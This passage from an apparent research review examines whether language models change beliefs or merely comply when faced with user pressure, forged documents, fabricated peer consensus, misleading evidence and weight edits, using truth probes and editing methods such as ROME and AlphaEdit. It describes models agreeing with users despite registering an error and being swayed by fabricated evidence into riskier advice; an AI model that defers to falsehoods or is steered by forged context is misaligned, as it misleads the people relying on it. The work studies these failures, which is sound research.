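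Small models show signs of both weighing evidence and deferring to the speaker. In Joswin and colleagues' experiments, a physician's hint reduced accuracy far more than the same hint from a first-year medical student, as expected if the models were weighing evidence. Wang and colleagues found almost no effect when users described themselves as beginners or experts. But models agreed more when an expert spoke as "I" than when the prompt reported the expert's view as "they", even though the change of pronoun adds no evidence about the answer. One study put the opinion before the question and the other put it after, which may explain why only one found an effect of expertise.

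Shapira and colleagues varied the source of a claim and who would see the answer, and measured how often models adopted the wrong option. A tester who repeated the experiment on an open-weight model could also measure the error signal. The tester would choose facts the model knows, vary the stated reliability of the person who says "Sydney", and tell the model that either the user or a private grader will see its answer. To measure the signal, the tester would compare the truth-probe scores of the Canberra and Sydney statements in the same conversation, just after the claim and again after the model agrees. The tester would then ask the model to book the diplomat's flight in a separate copy of the conversation.

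| Measurement | Misses the error | Registers it and defers | Registers it and is persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error signal just after the claim | Weak | Strong | Strong at first |
| Error signal after agreeing | Weak | Still strong | Weaker, especially with a reliable source |
| Answer to the private grader | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney |
| Flight booking | Either city | Canberra | Sydney |

In the grader's row, "Sydney" doesn't prove that the model was persuaded, because a model that has learned to agree automatically would also give that answer in private. But that model's error signal should stay strong after it agrees, and it should still book the flight to Canberra, so the signal and the booking best separate deference from persuasion. A model could also be partly deferring and partly persuaded. If a reliable source weakens the signal but the model still answers "Canberra" more often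 to the grader than to the user, the source has partly changed the model's belief, and the user's presence accounts for the rest of the change in its answer.

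## Fake context: fabricated documents, peers and conversation histories

A model may repeat a claim from a forged encyclopedia page without believing it, even when no user is pressing it to agree, because people often want a model to report what a document says. If the page gives Sydney as Australia's capital and the model answers "Sydney", it could be summarising the page or stating its own belief.

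### When a model should follow a document

Researchers call a clash between supplied text and stored knowledge a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from conflicts among the documents in a context, and from inconsistencies within stored knowledge, which appear when a model answers two wordings of a question differently. Context-memory conflicts are common in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. Developers do this because the documents are often more recent or more detailed than the model's stored knowledge, so a model that always relied on that knowledge instead would gain nothing from them.

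Some documents are wrong, of course. In 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because its language model had followed a joke on a forum, as Pham Van and Tran recount in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026). They argue that whether a model should follow a document depends on how often documents are right wherever the model is in use. Give an answer +1 if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the model abstains. If a share π of the documents is right, a model that follows a fixed rule has an average score of

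S(π) = π · S(right documents) + (1 − π) · S(wrong documents).

To measure these scores, they kept each question the same and changed only the facts supplied with it. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that mostly follow the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 out of 100 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Without any supplied facts, the model answered 43.4 per cent of the questions correctly and 44.6 per cent wrongly, for a score of −1.2. Taking 70 and −60 as round figures for the follower, it does better than stored knowledge whenever

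70π − 60(1 − π) > −1.2,

or when more than about 45 per cent of the documents are right. Adopting a document's claim is therefore not a fault in itself. A model can be following the better of the two policies and still fall for most forged pages.

The ideal model would follow good documents and reject bad ones, but it can't distinguish them by how strongly they disagree with it. Pham Van and Tran examined AdaCAD, a method that gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. With wrong documents, Llama-3.1-8B's average weight on the document was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). The model needs other evidence to judge which is mistaken, such as the source's record or how firmly the model holds the fact, just as it does when a user makes a claim.

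A model can also know that a document is wrong and fail to use that knowledge. Pham Van and Tran gave Qwen and Llama wrong contexts for questions the models could answer unaided. With a plain prompt that allowed the models to use their own knowledge, Qwen answered correctly in only 8.2 per cent of cases and Llama in 12.0 per cent. Pham Van and Tran then had the models write notes before answering on what they knew, including whether it confirmed or contradicted particular supplied facts. Accuracy rose to 67.0 per cent for Qwen and 32.2 per cent for Llama, so in most cases Qwen could still recall the correct fact with the false one in the context. The notes don't establish what the model took to be true before it wrote them, since the request to look for contradictions may have changed that.

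### What the question asks for

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), five models read one sentence asserting a false answer to a question, then answered the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. When the false sentence came after the model's own answer in the conversation, the rate fell to 85.1 per cent for Claude and 84.0 per cent for GPT-5.5.

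Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. The models followed the document almost every time when they were told to rely only on it. When they were told to use their own knowledge, with the false sentence still in the prompt, the rate fell to between 6 and 71 per cent, depending on the model. For the models at the lower end, the near-total agreement with a lone document mostly reflects that they treated the question as being about the document. The higher rates are harder to interpret, because a model may also follow the document when it has no firm answer of its own.

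Once a model had committed to an answer, a false sentence was less likely to change it when the fact was familiar. In the main experiment, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 84.6 per cent of the least popular third of the 450 questions and 53.8 per cent of the most popular third. A model that weighs evidence should behave roughly this way. But without a prior commitment, four of the five models followed the document at least 94 per cent of the time even on the most popular third.

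How the false text is written also affects whether models follow it. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies that seemed to contradict each other. Models kept their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time in the first, but followed the document about 96 per cent of the time in the second. The first study swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still pointed to the original name. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Attribution has a smaller effect. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), putting "Someone said that" before new information reduced its effect on models' probabilities by 2.0, 4.8 and 5.4 percentage points in three set-ups. More of the probabilities also moved in the wrong direction, so the models weren't simply discounting hearsay.

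### Scoring a fact by its neighbours

If a model's answer is easy to overturn, the model may never have held it as more than an isolated association. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, propose a score for this, called Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB). They take a fact and write several related questions about its answer. Some ask about an attribute of the answer, some about a consequence of the fact, and some ask the model to pick the right entity from similar ones. The score is

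NCB = p(correct answer to the main question) × [p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ]^(1/m),

where each pᵢ is the share of runs in which the model answers related question i correctly. The second factor is the geometric mean, which punishes a single bad failure more than an ordinary average does. Suppose a model always names Canberra and answers four related questions correctly in 100, 100, 90 and 10 per cent of runs. The ordinary average is 0.75, but the geometric mean, and so the score, is 0.55. If the model always got one of the four wrong, the score would be zero.

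In one of their examples of what the score can detect, a model answered in every run that a railway started in Belfast, Maine, and mentioned that Belfast is in Waldo County. When asked directly whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After reading a context that placed another stop on the line in that county, it gave that stop as the starting point instead.

In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 runs. They then showed the model several invented AI agents giving the same wrong answer to each question, and its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent. Consistent answers in a clean context are therefore weak evidence that a model will keep those answers against a fabricated consensus.

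The main experiments compared facts with high and low NCB scores, again using only facts that the models had answered with perfect consistency. The table gives accuracy for the bottom and top 35 per cent after a single piece of interference, which came either from invented peers or from text attributed to sources such as blogs and academic papers.

| Model | Peers, low NCB (%) | Peers, high NCB (%) | Sources, low NCB (%) | Sources, high NCB (%) |
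|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 70.8 | 82.4 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 88.2 |

High-scoring facts held up better by 8 to 12 percentage points. When every peer gave the wrong answer, Qwen3-30B Instruct's accuracy was 62 per cent on low-scoring facts and 81 per cent on high-scoring ones. A single peer with the right answer raised accuracy noticeably in both groups. These figures are well above the 33.8 per cent the same model scored in the pilot under what seems to be similar pressure, so the size of the drop probably depends on details of the prompt.

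The NCB score may partly measure how well known a fact is. Another model rated each fact's popularity from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and 4 for low-scoring ones. The low-scoring facts were also harder. A fairer comparison would match facts on popularity before splitting them by NCB.

NCB also comes from clean runs, so it predicts whether an answer will change but doesn't show what happens to the belief when the answer changes. A tester could measure that by asking the same related questions with the false peers still in the context. A model that had adopted the peers' answer only for the main question would keep answering the related questions as before.

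There is some indirect evidence that the correct answer often remained available. Asking Qwen3-30B Instruct to reconsider in a second turn raised its accuracy on low-scoring facts from 70.8 to 83.5 per cent, although the peers' answers were still in the context. Reasoning step by step before answering gave mixed results, and for Qwen2.5-32B it made the low-scoring facts more fragile. Some of the interference consisted only of true statements about a similar entity, such as facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer is Newton. A model that then switches to "Leibniz" does so because the name has become easier to produce, not because it was told a false answer.

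Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer whatever text preceded the question. On 100 newly taught facts, accuracy under interference was 60.6 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for the better of two ordinary training methods. But they acknowledge the risk that a model that has learned to ignore its context may also ignore corrections.

### Fabricated evidence

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with more sophisticated fake context than bare assertions or unanimous peers. Its dataset, MisBelief, contains 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, each with fabricated supporting evidence. Expert readers judged 89.5 per cent of the evidence credible. The models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without the evidence.

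| Model | Obvious falsehoods, before → after | Subtle distortions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.19 → 2.86 | 1.94 → 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.67 → 3.18 | 2.56 → 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 1.28 → 3.00 | 2.03 → 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 1.38 → 2.37 | 2.09 → 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues report that ratings rose by 93.0 per cent on average, but this percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. GPT-5's rise from 1.94 to 3.91 is about 102 per cent, and the same change on a scale from 0 to 4 would be 210 per cent. The changes in points are large and easier to interpret. Newer and more capable models were no less susceptible, and reasoning made Qwen-turbo more susceptible, perhaps because it used its reasoning to work out how the evidence fitted together. Crude evidence had little effect and sometimes lowered the ratings.

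The ratings are answers the models stated when asked to judge a claim in light of the evidence shown, though Wan and colleagues describe them as internal beliefs. A reader with no other information should rate a claim higher after seeing a credible-looking report, and a model may well have no other information about subtle distortions of news stories. The obvious falsehoods are a better test because stored knowledge contradicts them, and GPT-5's average rating for these stayed just below the midpoint of the scale.

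Wan and colleagues also tested whether fabricated evidence changes a model's advice, which is less directly tied to the attacked question than its ratings are. They gave the models 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, with and without the evidence. GPT-5 changed 29 per cent of its suggestions and Qwen2.5-72B changed 37.6 per cent, often from cautious advice to riskier advice. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but the result suggests that the evidence affected more than the ratings. Advice to act on a false claim can cause harm whether or not the model believed the claim.

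Warnings partly reversed the effect, even with the evidence still in place. When a second model pointed out what the evidence seemed designed to achieve, GPT-5's average for subtle distortions fell from 3.91 to as low as 2.81. A tester would also need to attach such warnings to genuine evidence to find out whether they improve judgement or only make models more suspicious.

### Whether uncertainty reveals an injected falsehood

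A model that gives a false answer while still holding the true one might be less certain of its words. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, tested this on seven models, using questions that each model normally answered correctly. They added one of three things to the question: an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or a statement about something unrelated. They measured uncertainty mainly by entropy,

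H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

summed over the ten likeliest tokens at each position and averaged over the answer. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The table shows entropy on trivia questions for three of the models, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No attack | Told to answer wrongly | False statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
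| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.28 | 0.75 (75.1%) | 0.33 (61.2%) | 0.48 (82.0%) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.19 | 0.51 (27.5%) | 0.22 (36.4%) | 0.25 (70.5%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.60 (56.8%) | 0.19 (30.8%) | 0.28 (76.4%) |

The instruction to answer wrongly raised uncertainty sharply, but false statements barely changed it. Phi-3.5-mini got more than two thirds of the questions wrong after reading a false statement and was slightly more certain of its answers than before. This is probably because a model told to give a wrong answer has thousands to choose from, whereas a false statement supplies one. Low entropy therefore shows that the model had one obvious answer to give, which would be true whether it believed the statement or only copied the name from it.

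Fastowski and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect attacks from the uncertainty of the answers. Classifiers built for one kind of attack had an average AUROC of 87 to 95 per cent, but a general one reached only 59, where chance is 50. Uncertainty is therefore a poor way to detect attacks when the defender doesn't know which kind to expect. The unattacked examples were all correct answers, so the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise wrong answers, which would inflate even the higher scores.

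The unrelated statements contained nothing false about the question, but the seven models still lost about a quarter of their correct answers on average. Including neutral text in the clean condition controls for this kind of loss.

Model size did not reliably predict resistance to false statements. After reading one, LLaMA-2-13B kept 36.4 per cent of its correct trivia answers, while the smaller but newer LLaMA-3-8B kept 81.7 per cent. GPT-4o kept 93.4 per cent, which seems to conflict with the near-total deference that Jeripity Venkata found in newer models. The wording of the false statements probably explains much of the difference. Jeripity Venkata's sentences answered the question directly, while some of Fastowski and colleagues' did so only loosely. For example, models read that Marie Curie had won the Nobel Prize in Physiology before being asked who won it for discovering that genes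 can move on chromosomes.

### Where statements and actions part

Enough genuine text can also change a model. The debates in Geng and colleagues' experiments changed models' stated positions and their choice of tools by different amounts. The researchers also ran one-sided conversations in which one model used a single persuasive technique on another for ten rounds. The table shows the share of stated positions and actions that changed.

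| Technique | GPT-5, stated (%) | GPT-5, actions (%) | Claude-4-Sonnet, stated (%) | Claude-4-Sonnet, actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Appeals to values | 60.8 | 40.0 | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| Social norms | 62.9 | 43.9 | 22.4 | 38.9 |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 41.7 | 29.3 | 36.7 |
| Endorsement by elites | 64.4 | 41.1 | 15.1 | 43.9 |

The choice of persuasion technique clearly affected what the models said but had almost no effect on what they did. Of all the techniques, citing high-status supporters changed Claude-4-Sonnet's stated positions least and its actions most. Stated positions shifted within the first few rounds and then levelled off, while changes in action kept growing. A tester who measured both after two rounds would conclude that the model had changed mainly what it said, but might find after ten rounds that this was wrong.

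Part of the change in actions could be noise. If models often choose differently between runs anyway, that might explain why the rate was about 40 per cent whatever the model or technique. The change grew with conversation length, which suggests that the context had some effect, but a control in which the models talked about something else for ten rounds would show how much.

Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which part of a long text changed the model's answers. Grok 4 changed its stated position in about 90 per cent of cases after reading selected conservative books and reports. When they masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, it still changed in 83 to 90 per cent. The test was small, and it measured relevance by sentence similarity, which is imperfect. But if specific evidence about gun control, for example, had persuaded the model, removing most of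 that evidence should have reduced the effect. The model seems more likely to have picked up the general outlook of the texts, which could mean that it changed its beliefs or adopted a voice.

### A direction for factuality that reverses

A model's activations might help decide between these possibilities. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a truth probe's output over long conversations, mostly in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

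They began with yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the activations at that final word. This let them see how the model represents each answer, regardless of which one it would have given itself. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, which gave a direction in activation space much like those of earlier truth probes.

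To summarise how well the direction works on a set of questions, they used the margin

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ the factual answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ the non-factual one. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. A conversation that raises both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged, so the measure avoids the problem of a misplaced threshold. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe ranks the false answers above the true ones.

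In the first test, a short prompt told Gemma that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. With the direction fitted in an empty context, the margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after a couple of examples. Since Gemma had surely not come to believe that sound travels through a vacuum, the direction had evidently been tracking the answer that the situation called for, which in ordinary conversations is the true one.

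Lampinen and colleagues then controlled for this failure by refitting the direction on questions from both empty and opposite-day contexts, labelled by the real facts. A direction that tracked the expected answer would misclassify the opposite-day examples, so fitting both sets required one that tracked the facts even when the expected answer reversed. They used the refitted direction in the later experiments.

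The researchers next gave Gemma two scripted conversations as though it had written the model's replies, and tested it at successive points. In one script, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on basic science questions but went from positive to negative on questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed in a similar pattern.

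| Questions | Empty context, correct (%) | After consciousness conversation (%) | After chakras conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The chakras result is the clearer of the two, since the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is open to dispute. Forged replies are enough to produce the reversal but aren't necessary, since it also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversal appeared in all the layers where the probe worked. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and very slight in the 4-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smaller model makes less use of long contexts.

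Stories had much less effect than the conversations. Gemma's representation of related facts hardly moved after it had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved only a little more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious. False content in the context was therefore not enough to cause the reversal, and it mattered whether the model appeared to have asserted that content as itself.

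### A changed belief, a role or a changed direction

The simplest explanation is that Gemma's belief changed within the conversation, since its answers and activations changed together, and only on the topic under discussion. A probe that tracks belief should respond to context, because new evidence should change how a model judges related statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that truth directions respond to earlier sentences that support or contradict a statement. Moving a premise's activations along a truth direction also moved the conclusion's, which suggests that models use these directions to draw inferences. But the probes also reacted to context that should have made no difference, so a change in a probe's score doesn't always reflect a reasonable update.

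Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model took up a role. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn, which a settled belief would not do. In another test, they extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved part of the way back but didn't become positive. The role explanation also fits the weak effect of stories and the drop in accuracy on identity questions after the model had played a god.

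Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model always answered in character when asked who it was, but its truth-probe scores moved little towards the character's worldview. Falsehoods the character would have accepted did keep higher scores than matched falsehoods the character would have rejected. If role-play normally leaves the truth direction mostly intact, then calling Gemma's behaviour role-play doesn't explain why its direction reversed.

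The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. Sturgeon and colleagues used a description of a character or a list of biographical facts, while the Gemma experiment used a long conversation in which the model appeared to have argued for the claims itself. The experiments also used different models and topics. A role built up over many replies may affect a model more deeply than one assigned in a prompt, but nobody has compared the two on the same model with the same false claims.

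Taking up a role can also be a change of belief. If the role governs the model's reasoning and actions as well as its answers throughout a conversation, then the model treats the role's claims as true in that conversation. The script with two speakers shows how easily this state can change, and the model's stored knowledge presumably survives it, but neither fact helps someone who relies on the model while it is still in the role.

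The third reading is that the direction's meaning changed, so that a high score no longer indicated what the model took to be true. The opposite-day examples show that this can happen. The refitted direction rules out one version, in which the score follows whatever answer an instruction calls for, but a conversation could still make the score stop matching the facts in a way those examples don't cover.

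Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how much a truth direction turns when text is added. For each statement, they had four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters prepare to write a true completion and a false one, and subtracted the activations to get a vector v. They did this with and without context and computed the angle

θ = arccos[(v_context · v_none) / (|v_context| |v_none|)].

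The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers, smallest in the middle layers, and never zero. Context that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the vector further than context that agreed with it. This affects probes because the remaining separation along the old direction is |v_context| cos θ, where θ is the angle. If the vector keeps its length, a turn of 60 degrees halves the separation, and only a turn of more than 90 degrees reverses it. Context usually lengthened the vector, which offset some of the loss. However, these vectors reflect what the model is about to argue for, which may not be what it believes.

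A rotation that affected every statement equally can't explain Gemma's results, because the same direction still worked for general facts. This also counts against a purely general shift towards falsehood. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), misleading sentences pull a model away from the correct answer through its truth direction, and altering Llama 3 8B's activations in that part of the space made the correct answer more probable again. The paper builds on the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, and false statements near other false ones. A model that reads several falsehoods should then assign a higher probability to further falsehoods on any subject. This may partly explain Gemma's results, but its accuracy on general facts fell by only four points.

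The steering experiments are better evidence for a change of meaning. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the point just before the model answers. In an empty context, steering along this direction pushes the model towards answering "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering pushed it towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation it still pushed towards "yes". So the effect of at least one direction can reverse during a conversation, though this isn't the direction they used for the margins. However, *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that being able to control which source a model follows doesn't show that the unedited model uses the same representation to choose.

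Better control questions would help test the third reading. Lampinen and colleagues' general questions were mostly about basic science, so they can't rule out a change of meaning confined to the subject of the conversation. In the Canberra case, a tester could add questions about capitals that the forged page doesn't mention. If the probe still ranks Wellington above Auckland as New Zealand's capital but now ranks Sydney above Canberra, the direction still works for capitals and the page has changed something specific to Australia. If both pairs reverse, the probe is no use for capitals in this context. The probe can't show whether a specific change is a belief or a role that the model would drop when given a real task, so the tester would still need to have the model book the diplomat's flight.

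## Weight edits aimed at single facts

Unlike a forged page, a weight edit persists in a fresh context. If an edited model answers "Sydney" there, the edit may have changed its stored knowledge or only its response to that question.

### How an editor rewrites one fact

The edit here replaces the subject-relation-object triple (Australia, capital, Canberra) with (Australia, capital, Sydney). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The paper first used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name and then restores single activations, to find where the model retrieves such facts. The results pointed to the small neural networks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

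Each of these networks ends with a matrix of weights, W, which turns one list of numbers into another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that any such matrix can work as a memory that takes a key k and returns the value Wk. When the model processes "Australia", the matrix receives a key k* for that subject and returns a value that helps the later layers produce "Canberra". ROME records k* and searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Sydney" when v* replaces the matrix's normal output. The edit then requires a new matrix, Ŵ, that returns v* for k*.

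Many matrices would do this, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs everything else. If K holds the keys of many other pieces of text and V the values they now return, the problem is to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*.

The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), with C = KKᵀ.

The matrix C measures how much ordinary keys use each direction, and editors estimate it from a large body of text. The added term is a "rank-one" matrix, meaning one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and it also affects other subjects. The output for another key k moves by the change made for Australia multiplied by k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, where k* is Australia's key. If this fraction is 0.1 for New Zealand, New Zealand's value moves a tenth as much as Australia's, which may or may not be enough to change an answer.

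Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact had much worse side effects in the original tests. It made the model GPT-J give every new answer, but it also made nearly 90 per cent of the model's answers about neighbouring subjects wrong.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a stricter safeguard. Its developers collect the keys K₀ of facts they want to keep and find a matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. They multiply the update Δ by P before adding it, so that

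(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

and the protected facts return exactly the values they did before. Suppose, in an invented case, that keys have three entries and the third is zero for every protected fact. An update that acts only on the third entry can't affect any of them. If Australia's key is (2, 1, 0.5), the editor can still reach v* by making that part of the update twice as large as the change it wants.

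Real keys use almost every direction a little, so AlphaEdit has to treat weakly used directions as if they were free. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit's edits to Llama-3-8B still disturbed other knowledge. The disturbance grew as edits accumulated and often exceeded that of MEMIT, a successor to ROME that does not restrict edits to free directions. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit also computes the free directions only once, from a fixed sample of knowledge, so facts outside that sample are not guaranteed protection.

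### Why the edited answer is weak evidence

ROME searches for a value vector, v*, that makes the model answer "Sydney", so asking the edited model for Australia's capital mostly checks that the search worked. The formula doesn't specify what the model retrieves when it reads "Canberra", which has a different key, so the model may still call Canberra the seat of government.

A tester can also make the opposite error and conclude that an edit has spread to a consequence when it hasn't. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) cites earlier work showing that methods of this kind are particularly prone to overfitting on the subject. An overfitted model tends to produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up. If "Australia" now triggers "Sydney" whatever the question is, the model will also say that parliament sits in Sydney. It is safer to ask about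 a consequence with a different answer, such as which state the capital is in. A model that uses the edited fact should say New South Wales.

### Surface compliance

Gu and colleagues made the most direct test of whether an edit replaces the old answer. They edited 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three methods: AlphaEdit; RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to work out its updates; and UltraEdit, which needs no training of its own. The edits in the main experiment were meant to correct errors rather than insert false answers, but they can be tested in the same way. For example, the model had named "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed this to John Russell Hind.

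| Editor | Exact match, earlier tokens supplied (%) | Exact match, unaided (%) | Likelihood margin | New answer chosen from options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | 18.10 | – | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 14.40 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 8.17 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 2.95 | 37.3 |

The first column uses teacher forcing, so a model already given "John Russell" only has to add "Hind". For UltraEdit on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the two exact-match scores were even further apart, at 74.20 and 23.29 per cent.

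The likelihood margin compares the probabilities that the edited model gives to the new and old answers:

margin = log p(new answer | question) − log p(old answer | question).

If the edited model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and "Canberra" 0.001, the margin is the natural log of 900, or 6.8. RLEdit's average margin of 8.17 means a typical ratio of about 3,500 to 1 in favour of the new answer. On paraphrased questions, RLEdit's margin was still 6.65, while UltraEdit's fell to 0.99, a ratio of less than 3 to 1.

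For the last column, Gu and colleagues showed the edited model the question with the old and new answers as options. They call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer unaided but doesn't choose it from the options. Despite its large margin, the model edited with RLEdit chose the new answer only 41.9 per cent of the time.

The two scores set limits on how common surface compliance is. If they cover the same items, it affects at least 30.6 per cent of RLEdit's edits and 21.2 per cent of UltraEdit's, because the models wrote the new answer for that many more items than they chose it for. For AlphaEdit, it affects at most 20.6 per cent and possibly none. An appendix suggests that some of the multiple-choice results cover only part of the items, so these limits are rough.

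The unedited model, which serves as the baseline, chose the new answer 33.7 per cent of the time. Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit lowered this rate, but their own table shows both slightly above it. Measured as a share of the largest possible shift from the baseline in each format, AlphaEdit achieved 73 per cent in unaided answers and 69 per cent in choices. The figures are 66 and 12 for RLEdit, and 49 and 5 for UltraEdit. By this measure, AlphaEdit has almost no gap between answers and choices, while the other two have a very large one. AlphaEdit did less well when Slocum and colleagues tested it for belief depth, so passing a two-option test is only weak evidence of a deep change in belief.

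### What passages and further edits do to an edited fact

Gu and colleagues then put a short passage before the options. The table shows how often each model chose the new answer.

| Passage | Unedited (%) | AlphaEdit (%) | RLEdit (%) | UltraEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Supports the new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Unrelated | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
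| Supports a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer 79.4 per cent of the time, but only 5.9 per cent when it was shown a passage supporting the old answer. A passage changed the unedited model's answers about as easily. With one passage supporting the new answer, it gave that answer 88.5 per cent of the time, even though Gu and colleagues had kept only facts on which its answer was stable. The passages for the old answer also came from the model itself, during the check that selected those facts. The drop after editing doesn't prove that the edit was fragile, because this model normally changes its answer to match a passage, whether the fact was edited or learned.

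The unrelated passages are more informative because they give the model no reason to change its mind. AlphaEdit's rate fell by only ten points, which suggests many of its edits are fairly sturdy. When a passage supported a third answer that wasn't among the options, the edited models chose "uncertain" much more often. Gu and colleagues call this a cognitive deadlock, but "uncertain" is a sensible choice for a reader whose only source contradicts both options.

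Editing the same facts again made the correct answers harder to restore. In a second round, Gu and colleagues replaced the correct answers with false ones, which is closer to an attack. The model then chose the false answer 56.6 per cent of the time with AlphaEdit, 8.4 with RLEdit and 8.0 with UltraEdit. They don't report how often the unedited model chose these false answers, so it is unclear how much of this the edits caused. After a third round restored the correct answers, the model chose them 56.8, 27.8 and 34.2 per cent of the time, respectively. These rates were below the first-round rate for every editor, and RLEdit's was also below the unedited model's.

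Gu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to residues that conflicting edits leave in the weights. General damage from repeated editing could also explain it, because each model had received 3,000 edits by then, and AlphaEdit's scores on standard benchmarks fell steadily as edits accumulated. Running the second round of edits on unrelated facts would distinguish the two explanations. In either case, editing a tampered model back to "Canberra" may not restore its original state.

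### Whether the options revive the old answer

A list of options shows the model its old answer again. If a model edited to say that Australia's capital is "Sydney" picks "Canberra" from a list, the list may have prompted that choice. Older knowledge that the list brought up could override an edit that is still in place.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied this kind of prompting. They put one of three texts before the edited question: an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question such as whether Joe Biden is the US president, when the edit had changed the president to someone else. Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit always gave the new answer when asked plainly, but it returned to the old one in 72.5 per cent of cases after the summary, 68.2 per cent after the repetition and 34.5 per cent after the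 question. Xie and colleagues had kept only cases that reverted after editing with ROME or one of two other methods, so these rates don't apply to edits in general. AlphaEdit was not used in that selection, but its edits still reverted more often than ROME's after the summary and the repetition.

The extra text weakened the edit's effect inside the model but did not remove it. Even with that text, the new answer ranked ahead of the old one at the last token of the subject throughout the early layers. Particular attention heads then introduced the old answer in later layers. After a ROME edit, switching off those heads cut the old answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and raised the new one's from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent.

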